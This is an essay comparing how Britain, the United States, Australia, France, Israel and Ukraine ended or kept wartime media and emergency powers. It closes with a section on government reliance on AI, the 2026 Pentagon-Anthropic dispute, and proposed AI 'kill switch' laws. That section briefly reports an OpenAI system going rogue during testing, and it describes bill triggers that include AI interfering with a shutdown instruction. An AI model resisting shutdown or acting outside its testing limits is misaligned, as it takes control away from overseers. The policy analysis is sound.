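MPs complained about the Ministry of Information (MOI) for nearly three years. On 1 June 1943 two MPs asked whether it would continue after the war, and Attlee, then deputy prime minister, said that the government had not decided (Hansard, 1943). Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal, told him that no government action would be more popular than closing it. Rupert De la Bère, a Conservative, wanted it gone "lock, stock and barrel".

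By the debate of June 1944, MPs from several parties agreed that the ministry should not continue in peacetime. Burgin saw no peacetime use for its regional offices, headquarters or "snoopers". He reminded the House that Neville Chamberlain had promised in June 1939, before the ministry opened, that any peacetime body would deal only with publicity overseas. Frederick Montague, for Labour, said it would be humiliating to keep the propaganda machine going in peacetime. Beverley Baxter, a Conservative journalist, said Bracken had done the job so well that the ministry must not last a day longer than necessary.

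Montague also gave Conservatives a reason to worry. A parliamentary committee had suggested that official films might break down people's "psychological barriers" to national needs. If the government did this, he said, future Labour governments might have other barriers they wanted to break down. Each party could imagine the other using official propaganda, much as Republicans in Washington imagined Roosevelt using the OWI in 1944.

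The charge that the MOI already served one party was weaker than the American version. In April 1945 Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour MP, suggested that Conservative headquarters should pay Bracken's salary, according to Hansard (1945). He was objecting to the minister's speeches as an election approached, not to the ministry's films or posters. The Spectator had dismissed any danger that the ministry was teaching political doctrine at home in *The M.O.I. and After* (1944), though it was certain that the MOI would disappear in its existing form once the war ended.

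Bracken did little to defend the Ministry of Information. He told MPs in June 1944 that he had been the only member of the House to oppose setting it up, and that the Minister of Information would shortly be "sent to the knacker". When Tom Driberg asked that December whether the ministry would close after Germany's defeat or Japan's, Bracken replied that victims do not usually choose the date of their own execution (Hansard, 20 December 1944). The Cabinet would decide the date. His pledge to close the ministry also did not commit the government to ending all of its work. In October he had said that the Films Division would end with the ministry but that the government might well go on making films (Hansard, 1944).

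The pledge to abolish the ministry proved not to be binding. In April 1945 a Conservative MP asked Winston Churchill whether the government still meant to abolish it completely, and Churchill declined to say. In June, after Bracken had moved to another post, Anderson, by now Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the government was planning on the assumption that it would keep a smaller ministry during the war against Japan and then make each department responsible for its own publicity (Hansard, 1945). He added that no government could commit its successors. Labour won the election the following month, and on 24 October, more than two months after Japan's surrender, Attlee told MPs that he was still considering the matter (Hansard, 1945).

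Bracken and his critics did help to create the expectation that the ministry would close. By the end of 1944 MPs were mostly asking when that would happen and who would get the useful parts, such as the film unit and the photograph library. Attlee might also have found it harder to close the ministry if it had been popular. But hostility in the legislature and a minister's promise do not explain the timing, because the OWI closed before the MOI even though Davis had made no such promise.

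Attlee gave an administrative explanation for the delay. When he announced the closure in December 1945, he said that the ministry would continue until the future Central Office of Information was ready to take over its technical work (Hansard, 1945). Truman closed the OWI before there was a permanent replacement for its foreign work and left the State Department to design one. This was easier because Congress had already shrunk the OWI's domestic side, whereas the MOI was still running home campaigns for other departments.

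### Newspapers and temporary staff

Bracken said in 1944 that almost the whole British press disliked his ministry. He did not blame the papers, because newspapers resent any institution that can sift the news or stop them printing it. He made an exception for the *Daily Worker*, which the government had once banned.

American newspapers had more specific complaints. In March 1943 Charles Halleck, a Republican from Indiana, protested in the House that officials who wanted publicity in the papers were also cutting their supply of newsprint. He said that when offices ran short of ration forms, newspapers had printed them for housewives to cut out. He would choose newspapers over bureaucrats as guardians of people's rights, he said.

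In May 1945 Davis gave the publishers a stronger grievance. He suggested keeping American newspapers and magazines out of occupied Germany and having the OWI supply Germans with American news instead. He implied that the army had agreed. Truman telephoned General Eisenhower, then told reporters that Eisenhower had issued no such policy. The *Washington Daily News* called for the OWI's abolition. Truman had already proposed cutting the agency's budget from $58 million to $42 million. The House, "prodded" by the Scripps-Howard newspaper chain according to *Time*, cut it to $18 million.

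It is hard to tell whether publishers opposed the agencies on principle or out of self-interest, because a publisher who believed in a free press also stood to sell more papers if the government stopped supplying news. British newspapers had been fairly consistently hostile to the Ministry of Information since its first week, so their hostility cannot explain why it closed in one year rather than another. In Washington, press hostility mattered most when Congress had its own reasons to act.

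Many of the ministry's staff had come from advertising, publishing and film-making, according to Military History Matters. Bracken told MPs that they had "enlisted for a war job" and were not looking for government posts. If he was right, the MOI lacked officials whose careers depended on a crisis programme, one of the forces behind Higgs's ratchet.

He may have exaggerated how eager staff were to leave, since by November 1944 the ministry was asking temporary staff whether they would like to stay on in a successor organisation or elsewhere in the civil service (Hansard, 1944). The Ministry of Information's papers include one account in favour of a similar peacetime body, which would bring foreign journalists and official visitors to Britain. Attlee offered qualified staff a transfer, so not everyone who wanted to stay lost their job when the ministry closed. The transfers made closure easier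 to accept and allowed much of their work to carry on.

In the United States, a hostile columnist claimed that the OWI wanted to keep its people on the payroll for as long as possible. If so, it had little time to do this, because its remaining work ended only fifteen days after Truman's order. Staff in both countries probably resisted closure less because they had careers to go back to, but Truman would almost certainly have closed the OWI even if its staff had resisted more.

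### Victory

The strongest evidence that victory was a cause of the closures is what Truman did between April and August 1945. On 26 April, two weeks after taking office and before Germany surrendered, he discussed the war agencies' budgets with his budget director. In his memoirs, quoted in the Cold War Radio Museum's *President Truman confers on the abolishment of the Office of War Information*, he recalled thinking it safe to reduce some of them and to cut others drastically or even eliminate them. His list included the OWI.

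But when the House tried to cut the agency's budget to $18 million a few weeks later, Truman defended it. He said that abolishing some of its major functions now would "be a mistake" because the war was far from over. Generals Marshall and Eisenhower supported him. On 31 August, about two weeks after Japan's surrender, Truman signed the order closing the agency. His opinion of Davis and the newspapers' opinion of the OWI had probably not changed much over the summer, but the surrender had removed the one argument that had kept the agency going.

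British plans support the same conclusion, since Anderson's statement of June 1945 tied the MOI's survival to the war with Japan. If that war had lasted into 1947, most likely both countries would have kept a smaller version of their agency, and Congress would have continued trying to cut the American one's funding.

A clear victory ended the need for a war propaganda agency, but not for every wartime control. Britain's emergency regulations lasted until 1921, although it had won as clearly in 1918 as it did in 1945.

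### Causes that arrived together

Britain and the United States were too alike in 1945 for a comparison to show which of these causes mattered most. Both had just won the war, and both had competitive elections, a press that wanted the government out of its business, and wartime staff with other careers to return to. The only case that separates these safeguards from victory is the Domestic Branch in 1943, when the war was not yet won.

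The gap of six and a half months between the American and British closures does not establish a single cause either, because any of four circumstances could account for much of it. Truman was free to act by executive order, and Congress had already cut back the American agency two years earlier. Attlee decided to build a successor first, and Britain had changed its government only three weeks before Japan's unexpectedly early surrender.

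The effect of the British expiry clause is also hard to isolate. In May 1945, ministers revoked Regulation 2D, which had let them ban newspapers. They expected Parliament to press them about the power and had little further use for it, and nobody can say which reason mattered more.

The record does not show what a legislature would do about an agency that both parties found useful and neither saw as an electoral threat. The Office of Censorship came closest to being such an agency. Congress funded it generously in 1943, but Truman, not Congress, closed it in 1945.

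## Democracies that kept wartime media powers longer

Australia also won the war, and its newspapers disliked official control as much as British and American ones did, but its Department of Information stayed open until March 1950. French governments had a Ministry of Information, with interruptions, until 1974. Israel still censors security news under regulations that British officials issued in September 1945, and Ukraine has had a joint television news service since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. These countries may be closer to the norm than Britain and the United States, which closed their wartime information agencies quickly.

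| Country | What the government adopted | When the emergency ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Information ministry, press censorship, power to ban newspapers | 1945 | Central publicity office, voluntary defence notices |
| United States | Separate publicity and censorship agencies | 1945 | Foreign broadcasting, standby plans, emergency power over communications |
| Australia | One department for publicity and censorship | 1945 | The department until 1950, then much of its publicity work elsewhere |
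| France | Information ministry, later a state broadcasting monopoly | 1945, followed by colonial wars until 1962 | The ministry until 1974, the monopoly until 1982 |
| Israel | Military censorship inherited from British rule | It has not formally ended | The censorship, in a narrower form |
| Ukraine | Joint television news | It has not ended | The joint service, still running in November 2026 |

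### Australia's fight with its newspapers

The Australian government opened its Department of Information in Melbourne on 12 September 1939 and made it responsible for both propaganda and censorship. The minister seeking favourable coverage could therefore also block unfavourable reports.

Arthur Calwell, a Labor politician who had long quarrelled with the big newspaper owners, became minister in September 1943. In April 1944 Rupert Henderson, head of the newspaper proprietors' association, complained that the censors were cutting material unrelated to security. Calwell attacked him in public, and the censor cut Henderson's answer when the Sydney *Daily Telegraph* tried to print it. Its sister paper, the *Sunday Telegraph*, left blank spaces in place of the missing text, which the censorship rules forbade because the blanks showed readers that officials had removed something.

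Commonwealth officers, some of them armed, seized copies of the paper. Other Sydney newspapers took up the story, and officers seized their editions too. The owners went to the High Court, which temporarily stopped the government from interfering. The two sides then settled, and the government agreed that its censors would act only to protect defence security.

The Australian government went further against mainstream newspapers than Herbert Morrison did when he threatened the *Daily Mirror*, but it had to retreat within weeks because publishers could go to court, which a British newspaper banned under Regulation 2D could not do. The Australian censors also lost much of their freedom to cut political material while the war with Japan was still going on, so victory cannot explain that change.

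Press censorship ended with the war, and the wartime security law expired at the end of 1946. But the department's publicity side lasted until 1950. It made films, broadcast abroad on shortwave and advertised Australia to possible immigrants. The publicity work was especially useful to Calwell, who from 1945 was also the minister for immigration.

Labor lost the election of December 1949. The new prime minister, Robert Menzies, had been Minister for Information for nine months in 1940, but his government closed the department on 16 March 1950, less than three months after taking office, and divided its work among other departments. The department's New York news bureau, set up in 1940 to tell Americans about Australia's part in the war, stayed open and eventually became part of the foreign ministry.

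Australia gave up its censorship about as quickly as Britain did. Britain closed its ministry in 1946 and Australia closed its department in 1950, but the difference is partly one of names, because the British Labour government also kept its publicity staff and moved them into an office without a minister. The Australian case is more useful as evidence about who closes such a body, since the party that had run the department for eight years kept it and its opponents closed it almost as soon as they could.

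### France's ministry and its television news

France had several information ministries over 36 years, the first created in March 1938, a year and a half before the war. After France's defeat in 1940, the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Germany, ran its own propaganda, and the governments that followed the Liberation of 1944 rebuilt the ministry. Prime Minister Jacques Chaban-Delmas abolished it in 1969, and another government brought it back in 1973. French politicians repeatedly chose to have an information minister, rather than simply neglecting to close a wartime office.

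The French state's control of broadcasting was more continuous. In 1945 it took a monopoly of radio and ended the licences of the prewar private stations. Television came under the same monopoly. Some private stations broadcast to French listeners from across the border, but the state owned shares in several of them.

Alain Peyrefitte, who became Minister of Information in 1962, later recalled that his predecessor had shown him a row of buttons on the minister's desk for summoning the heads of radio and television. His predecessor said he called them every afternoon to settle the main points of the evening news. A 1964 law gave the broadcaster, now called the ORTF, its own board, but the government still appointed its director general and the minister still supervised it.

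Duff Cooper had roughly this much control over the BBC in the year after France fell, but in France such control lasted for much of a generation. War partly explains why, since French troops fought in Indochina until 1954 and in Algeria until 1962. During the Algerian war, officials repeatedly seized newspapers that reported on torture by the army. But the ministry lasted another twelve years after Algeria became independent.

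Political usefulness better explains those years. Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959 to 1969, thought most newspapers were against him and saw television as his way to reply. The ORTF's journalists went on strike in May 1968, partly over limits on their coverage of the student revolt, and the government afterwards dismissed or transferred dozens of them. De Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, told ORTF journalists in 1970 that, whether they liked it or not, they were "the voice of France".

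Britain's repeal of Regulation 2D does not show whether ministers would have given up a power they still wanted. French ministers still wanted power over the media and kept it through more than a decade of peace. Because the state already owned the broadcaster, a minister could influence the news without an emergency law or a censor, by telephoning someone whose job depended on the government.

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected president in May 1974, formed a government without an information minister, and a law passed that summer split the ORTF into seven organisations. France needed a new leader for this change, but not an opposition victory like Australia's, since Giscard came from the same side of politics as Pompidou. The state monopoly on broadcasting lasted until 1982, after the Socialists had taken power.

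A separate French power over the media lasted even longer. The emergency law of 1955, which Parliament passed for the war in Algeria, allowed officials to control the press, radio, films and plays during a state of emergency. President François Hollande used the same law after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. Johnson (2026) recounts in *Permanent Emergency* that he imposed the emergency for twelve days, but it lasted until 2017. Just before it ended, Parliament made several emergency powers permanent, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship.

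Johnson does not discuss the media, where the French Parliament moved in the opposite direction. When it first extended the emergency, in November 2015, it deleted the clause on controlling the press and broadcasting, though it let the interior minister block websites that promoted terrorism. The government wanted the police powers and was not using the press clause. British ministers made a similar choice in 1945, when they dropped the power to ban newspapers and kept controls on prices and shipping, but the French clause had been available for sixty years.

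### Israel's inherited censorship

The British administration in Palestine published new emergency rules on 27 September 1945, the day before President Truman signed the order closing the American Office of Censorship. The Palestine Gazette's *The Defence (Emergency) Regulations, 1945* (1945) replaced seven earlier orders and sets of regulations, the oldest from 1936. The war with Germany and Japan had ended, but Britain was facing a revolt by Jewish armed groups.

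The opening provisions let officials give orders by word of mouth, without publishing them in the official gazette. An order was valid even against someone who had never heard of it. Other provisions set up military courts and required newspapers to have a permit. The censor could forbid publication of anything he thought likely to harm defence, public safety or public order. This was a much wider test than military security, which guided the censors in London.

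Jewish lawyers in Palestine denounced the regulations. One of the fiercest critics, Yaakov Shimshon Shapira, later became Israel's justice minister. But when Israel declared independence in 1948, it kept most existing law, including these regulations, to avoid a legal vacuum. The new government was also at war and had an obvious use for them.

In practice, Israeli censorship became milder than the law allowed. Under an agreement between the army and the main newspaper editors, papers submitted stories on listed security subjects to the censor, and a committee settled disputes. The law remained in force, however, and in 1984 the authorities closed the newspaper *Hadashot* for several days after it reported, without clearance, that the defence minister had set up an inquiry into the deaths of two captured bus hijackers.

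Israel's Supreme Court narrowed the censor's power in 1989. The censor had cut a Tel Aviv newspaper's article criticising the head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. The court ruled that he could no longer stop a story because it embarrassed an official, but only if it was almost certain to cause substantial harm to security. Israeli journalists often avoid a ban by attributing a story to foreign reports.

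Israel's military censor is still active. In 2023, the year the war in Gaza began, it barred 613 articles and cut parts of 2,703 others, according to figures that the news site +972 Magazine obtained. The figures do not show how many of these decisions protected real military secrets.

Israel has two legal arrangements, and both remain in force. Parliament must regularly renew the state of emergency declared in 1948, which Johnson says has become routine. The 1945 regulations have no expiry date and do not depend on that declaration, so they would remain law if parliament let the emergency lapse, much as the American Espionage Act outlived the war for which Congress passed it.

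Johnson blames constitutions that specify how an emergency begins but not how it must end. He calls this the "exit problem" and prefers the German constitution, which sets out four kinds of emergency with separate rules. Israel fits his explanation poorly, because its constitution does provide for an exit, but parliament keeps voting against using it. There has been no comparable test of the German rules, because Germany has never declared a state of defence, the most serious of the four.

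Another, simpler defence of Israel's record is that the danger did not end. The country has fought a war in almost every decade of its existence. Its censorship is therefore good evidence that such powers can last for generations during a long emergency, but weak evidence that a democracy keeps them after the emergency ends.

### Ukraine's joint television news

Ukraine's main television groups began sharing a single news broadcast within days of the Russian invasion of February 2022. In March a presidential decree merged the national general-interest channels into one platform, United News, for the period of martial law. Its purpose included "ensuring a unified information policy", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Ukrainians usually call the service the telemarathon.

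On 4 April 2022 three Ukrainian channels outside the United News telethon, 5 Kanal, Espreso and Pryamyi, lost their places on the national digital broadcast network. They could still reach viewers in other ways, including online, so the measure was less severe than Morrison's ban on the *Daily Worker*. But they lost viewers who relied on an aerial. All three channels had been critical of President Volodymyr Zelensky.

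At first the public strongly supported the telemarathon. Suspilne, the public broadcaster, has since surveyed opinion of it ten times, each time asking about 2,500 people aged 18 to 70. The table uses six of these surveys, from Suspilne's *Барометр довіри до новин* ("Barometer of trust in news", 2026). The percentages exclude people who had not heard of the telemarathon.

| Survey | Trust it | Do not trust it | Watch daily | Never watch |
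|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 70% | 14% | 29% | 22% |
| April 2023 | 65% | 19% | 26% | 22% |
| November 2023 | 55% | 28% | 16% | 33% |
| May 2024 | 40% | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| July 2025 | 40% | 41% | 12% | 45% |
| June 2026 | 32% | 52% | 9% | 56% |

The last row is not perfectly comparable with the others because Suspilne changed its polling company in 2026 and included more people from villages. This is unlikely to explain the fall in viewing, since villagers were about twice as likely as people in large towns to get news from national television. Suspilne may also have an interest in the result, because it competes with the telemarathon for viewers and public money, but other surveys show a similar decline. In telephone polls reported by the Ukrainian News Agency, trust in the telemarathon fell from 69 per cent in May 2022 to 36 per cent in February 2024. Internews Ukraine's *Ukrainian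 Media. News Consumption and Trust in 2025*, which covered only towns of more than 50,000 people, put it at 38 per cent.

People who stopped watching could get news elsewhere. By June 2026, 64 per cent of respondents to Suspilne's survey got news from the messaging service Telegram, more than twice the share who got it from national television. British listeners who disliked the BBC's bulletins in 1941 had far fewer choices. The Ukrainian government therefore controls much less of the news than the phrase "unified information policy" suggests, although national television still reached 45 per cent of people aged 55 to 70.

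Critics also object to who appears on air. Censor.net's *Telethon "United News"* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of politicians' presence in February 2026 was pro-government and 4 per cent was opposition, according to a count by the media watchdog Detector Media. Nobody from the opposition parties European Solidarity or Batkivshchyna appeared that month. Batkivshchyna had been the opposition party seen most often until prosecutors opened a criminal case against its leader, Yulia Tymoshenko.

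Serhiy Leshchenko, an adviser in the president's office, defended the service in 2024, saying it prevented "media chaos" that Russia could exploit. In the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian troops were close to Kyiv and transmitters were under attack, a shared broadcast kept reliable news on the air even if one studio had to stop. That case is harder to make in the fifth year of the war, when more than half of the people who know of the service never watch it.

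By late 2026 the government was still paying for the telemarathon. Главком's *Телемарафон отримає ще 100 млн грн попри економію бюджетних коштів* (2026) reports that it was due to receive another 100 million hryvnias in October, bringing the year's spending on content to about 713 million. KP.UA's *Телемарафон продовжить працювати й у 2027 році* reports that the draft budget for 2027 set aside 1.6 billion for the telemarathon and foreign broadcasting together. That was about 4 per cent more than the year before.

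Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs the parliamentary committee on freedom of speech, tried to move 500 million hryvnias from the telemarathon's budget to media organisations damaged by Russian attacks. Коцюруба (2026), in *Юрчишин запропонував віддати 500 млн грн із бюджету телемарафону постраждалим медіа*, reported in late October that Yurchyshyn's amendment had failed. The US Congress made such a cut in 1943, partly because Republicans were looking ahead to an election. Ukraine does not hold elections under martial law, so its opposition has less power to act and loses less by waiting.

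Outside pressure has not ended the service either. In a report quoted in Bukvy's *European Commission hints Ukraine may need reformat state telethon*, the European Commission said Ukraine should reassess whether the telethon was the best platform for a free exchange of views. It called for a review again in 2026. The Commission has influence because Ukraine wants to join the European Union, but the Commission also has many other things to ask of Ukraine.

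On 18 November 2026, 5 канал, a channel that had lost its place in 2022, published *"Друг" Зеленського ціною в 1,6 мільярда* (2026), a long attack on the telemarathon's cost. The channel has an obvious interest in the matter, but the article quotes Zelensky accurately enough to explain his attachment to the marathon. In 2023 he called it "a friend" and a comrade he trusted.

The decree applies for the period of martial law, which parliament extends for 90 days at a time. Mykola Tochytskyi, then the culture minister, promised that the state would stop supporting the telemarathon when martial law ended, according to Censor.net's *European Commission's recommendations on United News have been taken into account*. The war that justified the power is still going on, so Ukraine has not failed to give it back. But the regular votes have not led parliament to reconsider the telemarathon separately,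 because voting against martial law would end the country's whole legal system for fighting the war.

### American emergencies that presidents renew

The United States tried to end permanent emergencies by law. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave presidents extra power in an emergency. President Truman had declared one of the four in 1950 for the Korean War, and later presidents relied on it during the Vietnam War.

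In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers that presidents held under the old emergencies, starting in 1978. Each new emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and the president had to name the powers he was using. Both houses of Congress were supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for decades they mostly didn't.

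The Act originally allowed Congress to end an emergency by its own vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not use such votes to overrule the executive, and Congress changed the Act to require a resolution that the president could veto. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

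An American president only has to sign a notice to renew an emergency, so the annual deadline is much weaker than Britain's wartime version, which required a vote in Parliament. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and every president since has renewed it.

Most of the long American emergencies support economic sanctions on foreigners. Elizabeth Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on the sanctions law of 1977, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress came to accept sanctions emergencies as a normal part of foreign policy. Their survival shows that a president can easily renew an emergency, but it is little evidence about media powers, because these emergencies did not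 give presidents control of newspapers or broadcasting.

Goitein is more worried about new emergency declarations. Trump made nine in the first eight months of his second term, while Joe Biden made eleven in four years. She argues that most of the nine were ways to avoid Congress. A declaration now gives a president access to 137 statutory powers, including the one over communications, which no president has used since the Second World War.

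Congress did end one emergency early. In April 2023 Biden signed a resolution ending the national emergency over Covid-19, about a month before he had planned to end it himself. He had opposed the resolution but did not veto it. The Act worked in this case because he already planned to give up the power soon.

### What the cross-national counts can show

The Covid-19 pandemic is useful for studying whether emergency powers persist because almost every democracy declared an emergency at the same time and for the same reason. Chrystie Swiney, a legal scholar, reviewed the orders of nearly 60 democracies in Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020). More than 90 per cent had set a time limit. The shortest was seven days, in New Zealand, and the longest was two years, in Britain. Most were between 15 days and three months.

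The exceptions were Costa Rica, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia and the United States. The United States is debatable, since a presidential emergency lapses after a year unless renewed. Nearly all the countries with end dates had extended their orders by June 2020, and New Zealand had done so at least seven times. Swiney thought end dates worked best when independent groups watched the government and publicised what it did.

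Her count measures what governments promised in the first months of the pandemic. To find out whether the powers persisted, someone would have to check each one in the same countries years later, because an emergency may end while its rules pass into ordinary law, as they did in France in 2017. Hungary's parliament, for example, changed the criminal code in March 2020 to make spreading falsehoods that obstructed the response to an emergency punishable by up to five years in prison. That change did not depend on how long the pandemic emergency lasted.

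Some of Swiney's historical examples are also weaker than she suggests. She wrote that two British emergency laws against Irish republicans were still in force, but the one from the early 1920s ended in 1973 and the one from 1939 lapsed in the 1950s. The first still lasted long enough to support her point. Of her four long states of emergency, one is Truman's from 1950, and the other three were in Algeria, Egypt and Syria, whose governments did not have to face free elections.

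In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than without one. They measured the overall quality of democracy, not whether a particular power remained after the emergency ended. The result also does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, and a severe crisis may lead to both an emergency and democratic decline.

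### How the choice of cases affects the answer

France and Israel are prominent examples of democracies that kept wartime media powers, while Britain and the United States are prominent examples of those that closed their agencies. Canada opened a Wartime Information Board in 1942 and closed it in 1945, passing some of its work to a smaller information service. Neutral Sweden set up a state information board in 1940 and also closed it in 1945. The Canadian and Swedish cases attract little attention, partly because the offices were small and closed on time.

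Johnson chose his two main examples because their emergencies had lasted, so they can show how a government fails to end an emergency but not how often this happens. A fair count would include every democracy that took wartime control of information, whatever happened afterwards, and would treat the legal power, the organisation, the activity and the stored capability as separate outcomes. Australia, for example, ended censorship quickly but closed the department late.

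France is also a difficult case because it stopped being a democracy in 1940, and its governments after 1944 inherited a broadcasting system that the occupation had changed. A study limited to countries that stayed democratic throughout the war would exclude France, and would probably make democracies seem more likely to have given up their wartime powers.

A small group of cases suggests that Britain and the United States were fairly typical in ending wartime press censorship after a clear victory, since Australia and Canada did the same. They were less typical in keeping ministers away from the daily news in peacetime. The important exception is France, where the government owned a national broadcaster, unlike in the United States. Britain also had a national broadcaster, but the BBC had recovered its independent board in 1941.

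### Emergencies with no clear end

Unlike the victors of 1945, Israel and Ukraine have had no surrender that would make keeping the controls look odd. Their parliaments have regular opportunities to end the emergency, but each vote takes place while there is still a threat. Voting against renewal is much riskier for a member than voting for it, because opponents may be blamed for the next attack, while one more renewal changes nothing that voters can see.

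Israel and Ukraine have kept their media controls longer than Canada did partly because they have faced enemies on their own territory. Because this comparison cannot separate the length of an emergency from the danger behind it, it does not show that Israel and Ukraine lack a safeguard Canada had, or that Canadian politicians would have behaved better in the same position.

In long emergencies, the controls have more often been narrowed than ended. The Israeli court narrowed them in 1989 by deciding what kind of harm could justify a ban. Australian publishers won a similar change in 1944 through a lawsuit and a settlement, without asking the government to end wartime censorship. Both disputes concerned a particular use of the power, so judges and ministers could limit it without declaring that the country was safe. Ukraine's parliament could likewise keep martial law in place while funding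 the telemarathon through a separate vote with its own end date, or while restoring the excluded channels' access to the broadcast network.

If the war in Ukraine ends in a ceasefire that both sides expect to break down, parliament will have to decide whether to extend martial law. The promise to stop funding the telemarathon depends on that decision. Ending martial law would also allow elections, so the politicians who benefit most from the telemarathon's coverage would have to give it up just as they began to campaign.

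## Whether obedient AI adopted in an emergency could be given up

The agencies that Britain and the United States closed in 1945 and 1946 were staffed by people. If a future government gave the same work to obedient AI, a leader who wanted to stop could do so easily, because the system would switch off when told to. Forcing an unwilling leader to stop would probably be harder than it was in the 1940s. Legislators would still resent a tool that might help their opponents win elections, and companies could still go to court. But budget cuts would do little to stop a system that is cheap to run, and there would be no staff doing the work who might resign in protest or return to jobs in advertising.

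### Using AI and controlling the companies that make it

A government whose officials or soldiers rely on AI to do their work in an emergency is in a different position from one that holds an emergency power over AI companies, such as the power to order one to shut its system down. A government can give up such a power by repealing a law or letting one expire, but to stop using AI it has to remove the software and either find another way to do the work or stop doing it.

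In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over permitted uses of the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and two days later the company refused.

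In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

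Hegseth asked for something close to obedient AI, a system limited by the law but not by its maker's rules. He had a serious argument, and a judge quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) agreed with him about the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down unexpectedly and causing a military operation to fail. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

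Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed emergency powers over AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026). Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported the proposal in July, just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), an amendment to a cyber security bill.

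| | US bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A Secretary of State |
| What the order can stop | An AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, run by a company earning at least $500 million a year from it | A data centre, or an AI system that it runs |
| What allows the order | An incident such as ten deaths from unintended behaviour, or interference with an instruction to shut down | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
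| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with a debate to follow |
| Review by a court | On a petition filed within 60 days | If ministers close premises or turn systems off to enforce the rules |
| Expiry date for the power | None | None |

The British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). In October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, instead promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI that acts on its own (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

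Neither shutdown proposal would do much to end a government's own use of AI. The American bill covers companies that offer their systems to others, so it would not apply to a department running a model on its own computers. If the department rented the model, the administration using it would have to order the shutdown. Both proposals would also have lasting effects. The British amendment would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, much as officials once kept censorship plans on standby. The American bill would require a company to preserve a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after shutting it down. Investigators would need the weights, but anyone who held them could restart the system.

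### Why an end might still be possible

The hopeful case is that legislatures, courts, rival companies and a free press could again force a government to stop. Courts have done the most so far. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". When Herbert Morrison banned the *Daily Worker* in 1941, the newspaper could not take him to court.

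A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed with Lin and upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law, by two votes to one. In April the court had refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

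Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the Pentagon use less AI. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The case is good evidence that a company can challenge a punishment in court, but not that a court would order a government to give up a system it was using lawfully.

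Competition between AI companies makes it easier for a government to drop any one of them. A Pentagon lawyer said that the department intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, nearly seven months after the order to remove them, but the Pentagon was changing suppliers rather than giving up AI. Competition also makes it harder for a company to refuse a customer's demands, because the customer can go to a more compliant one.

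The White House seems to have found it hard to do without Anthropic. In May 2026, two months after the Pentagon labelled the company a danger, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had just built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. This is probably the most direct evidence from 2026 on whether a government can give up a capable AI system, and it is discouraging.

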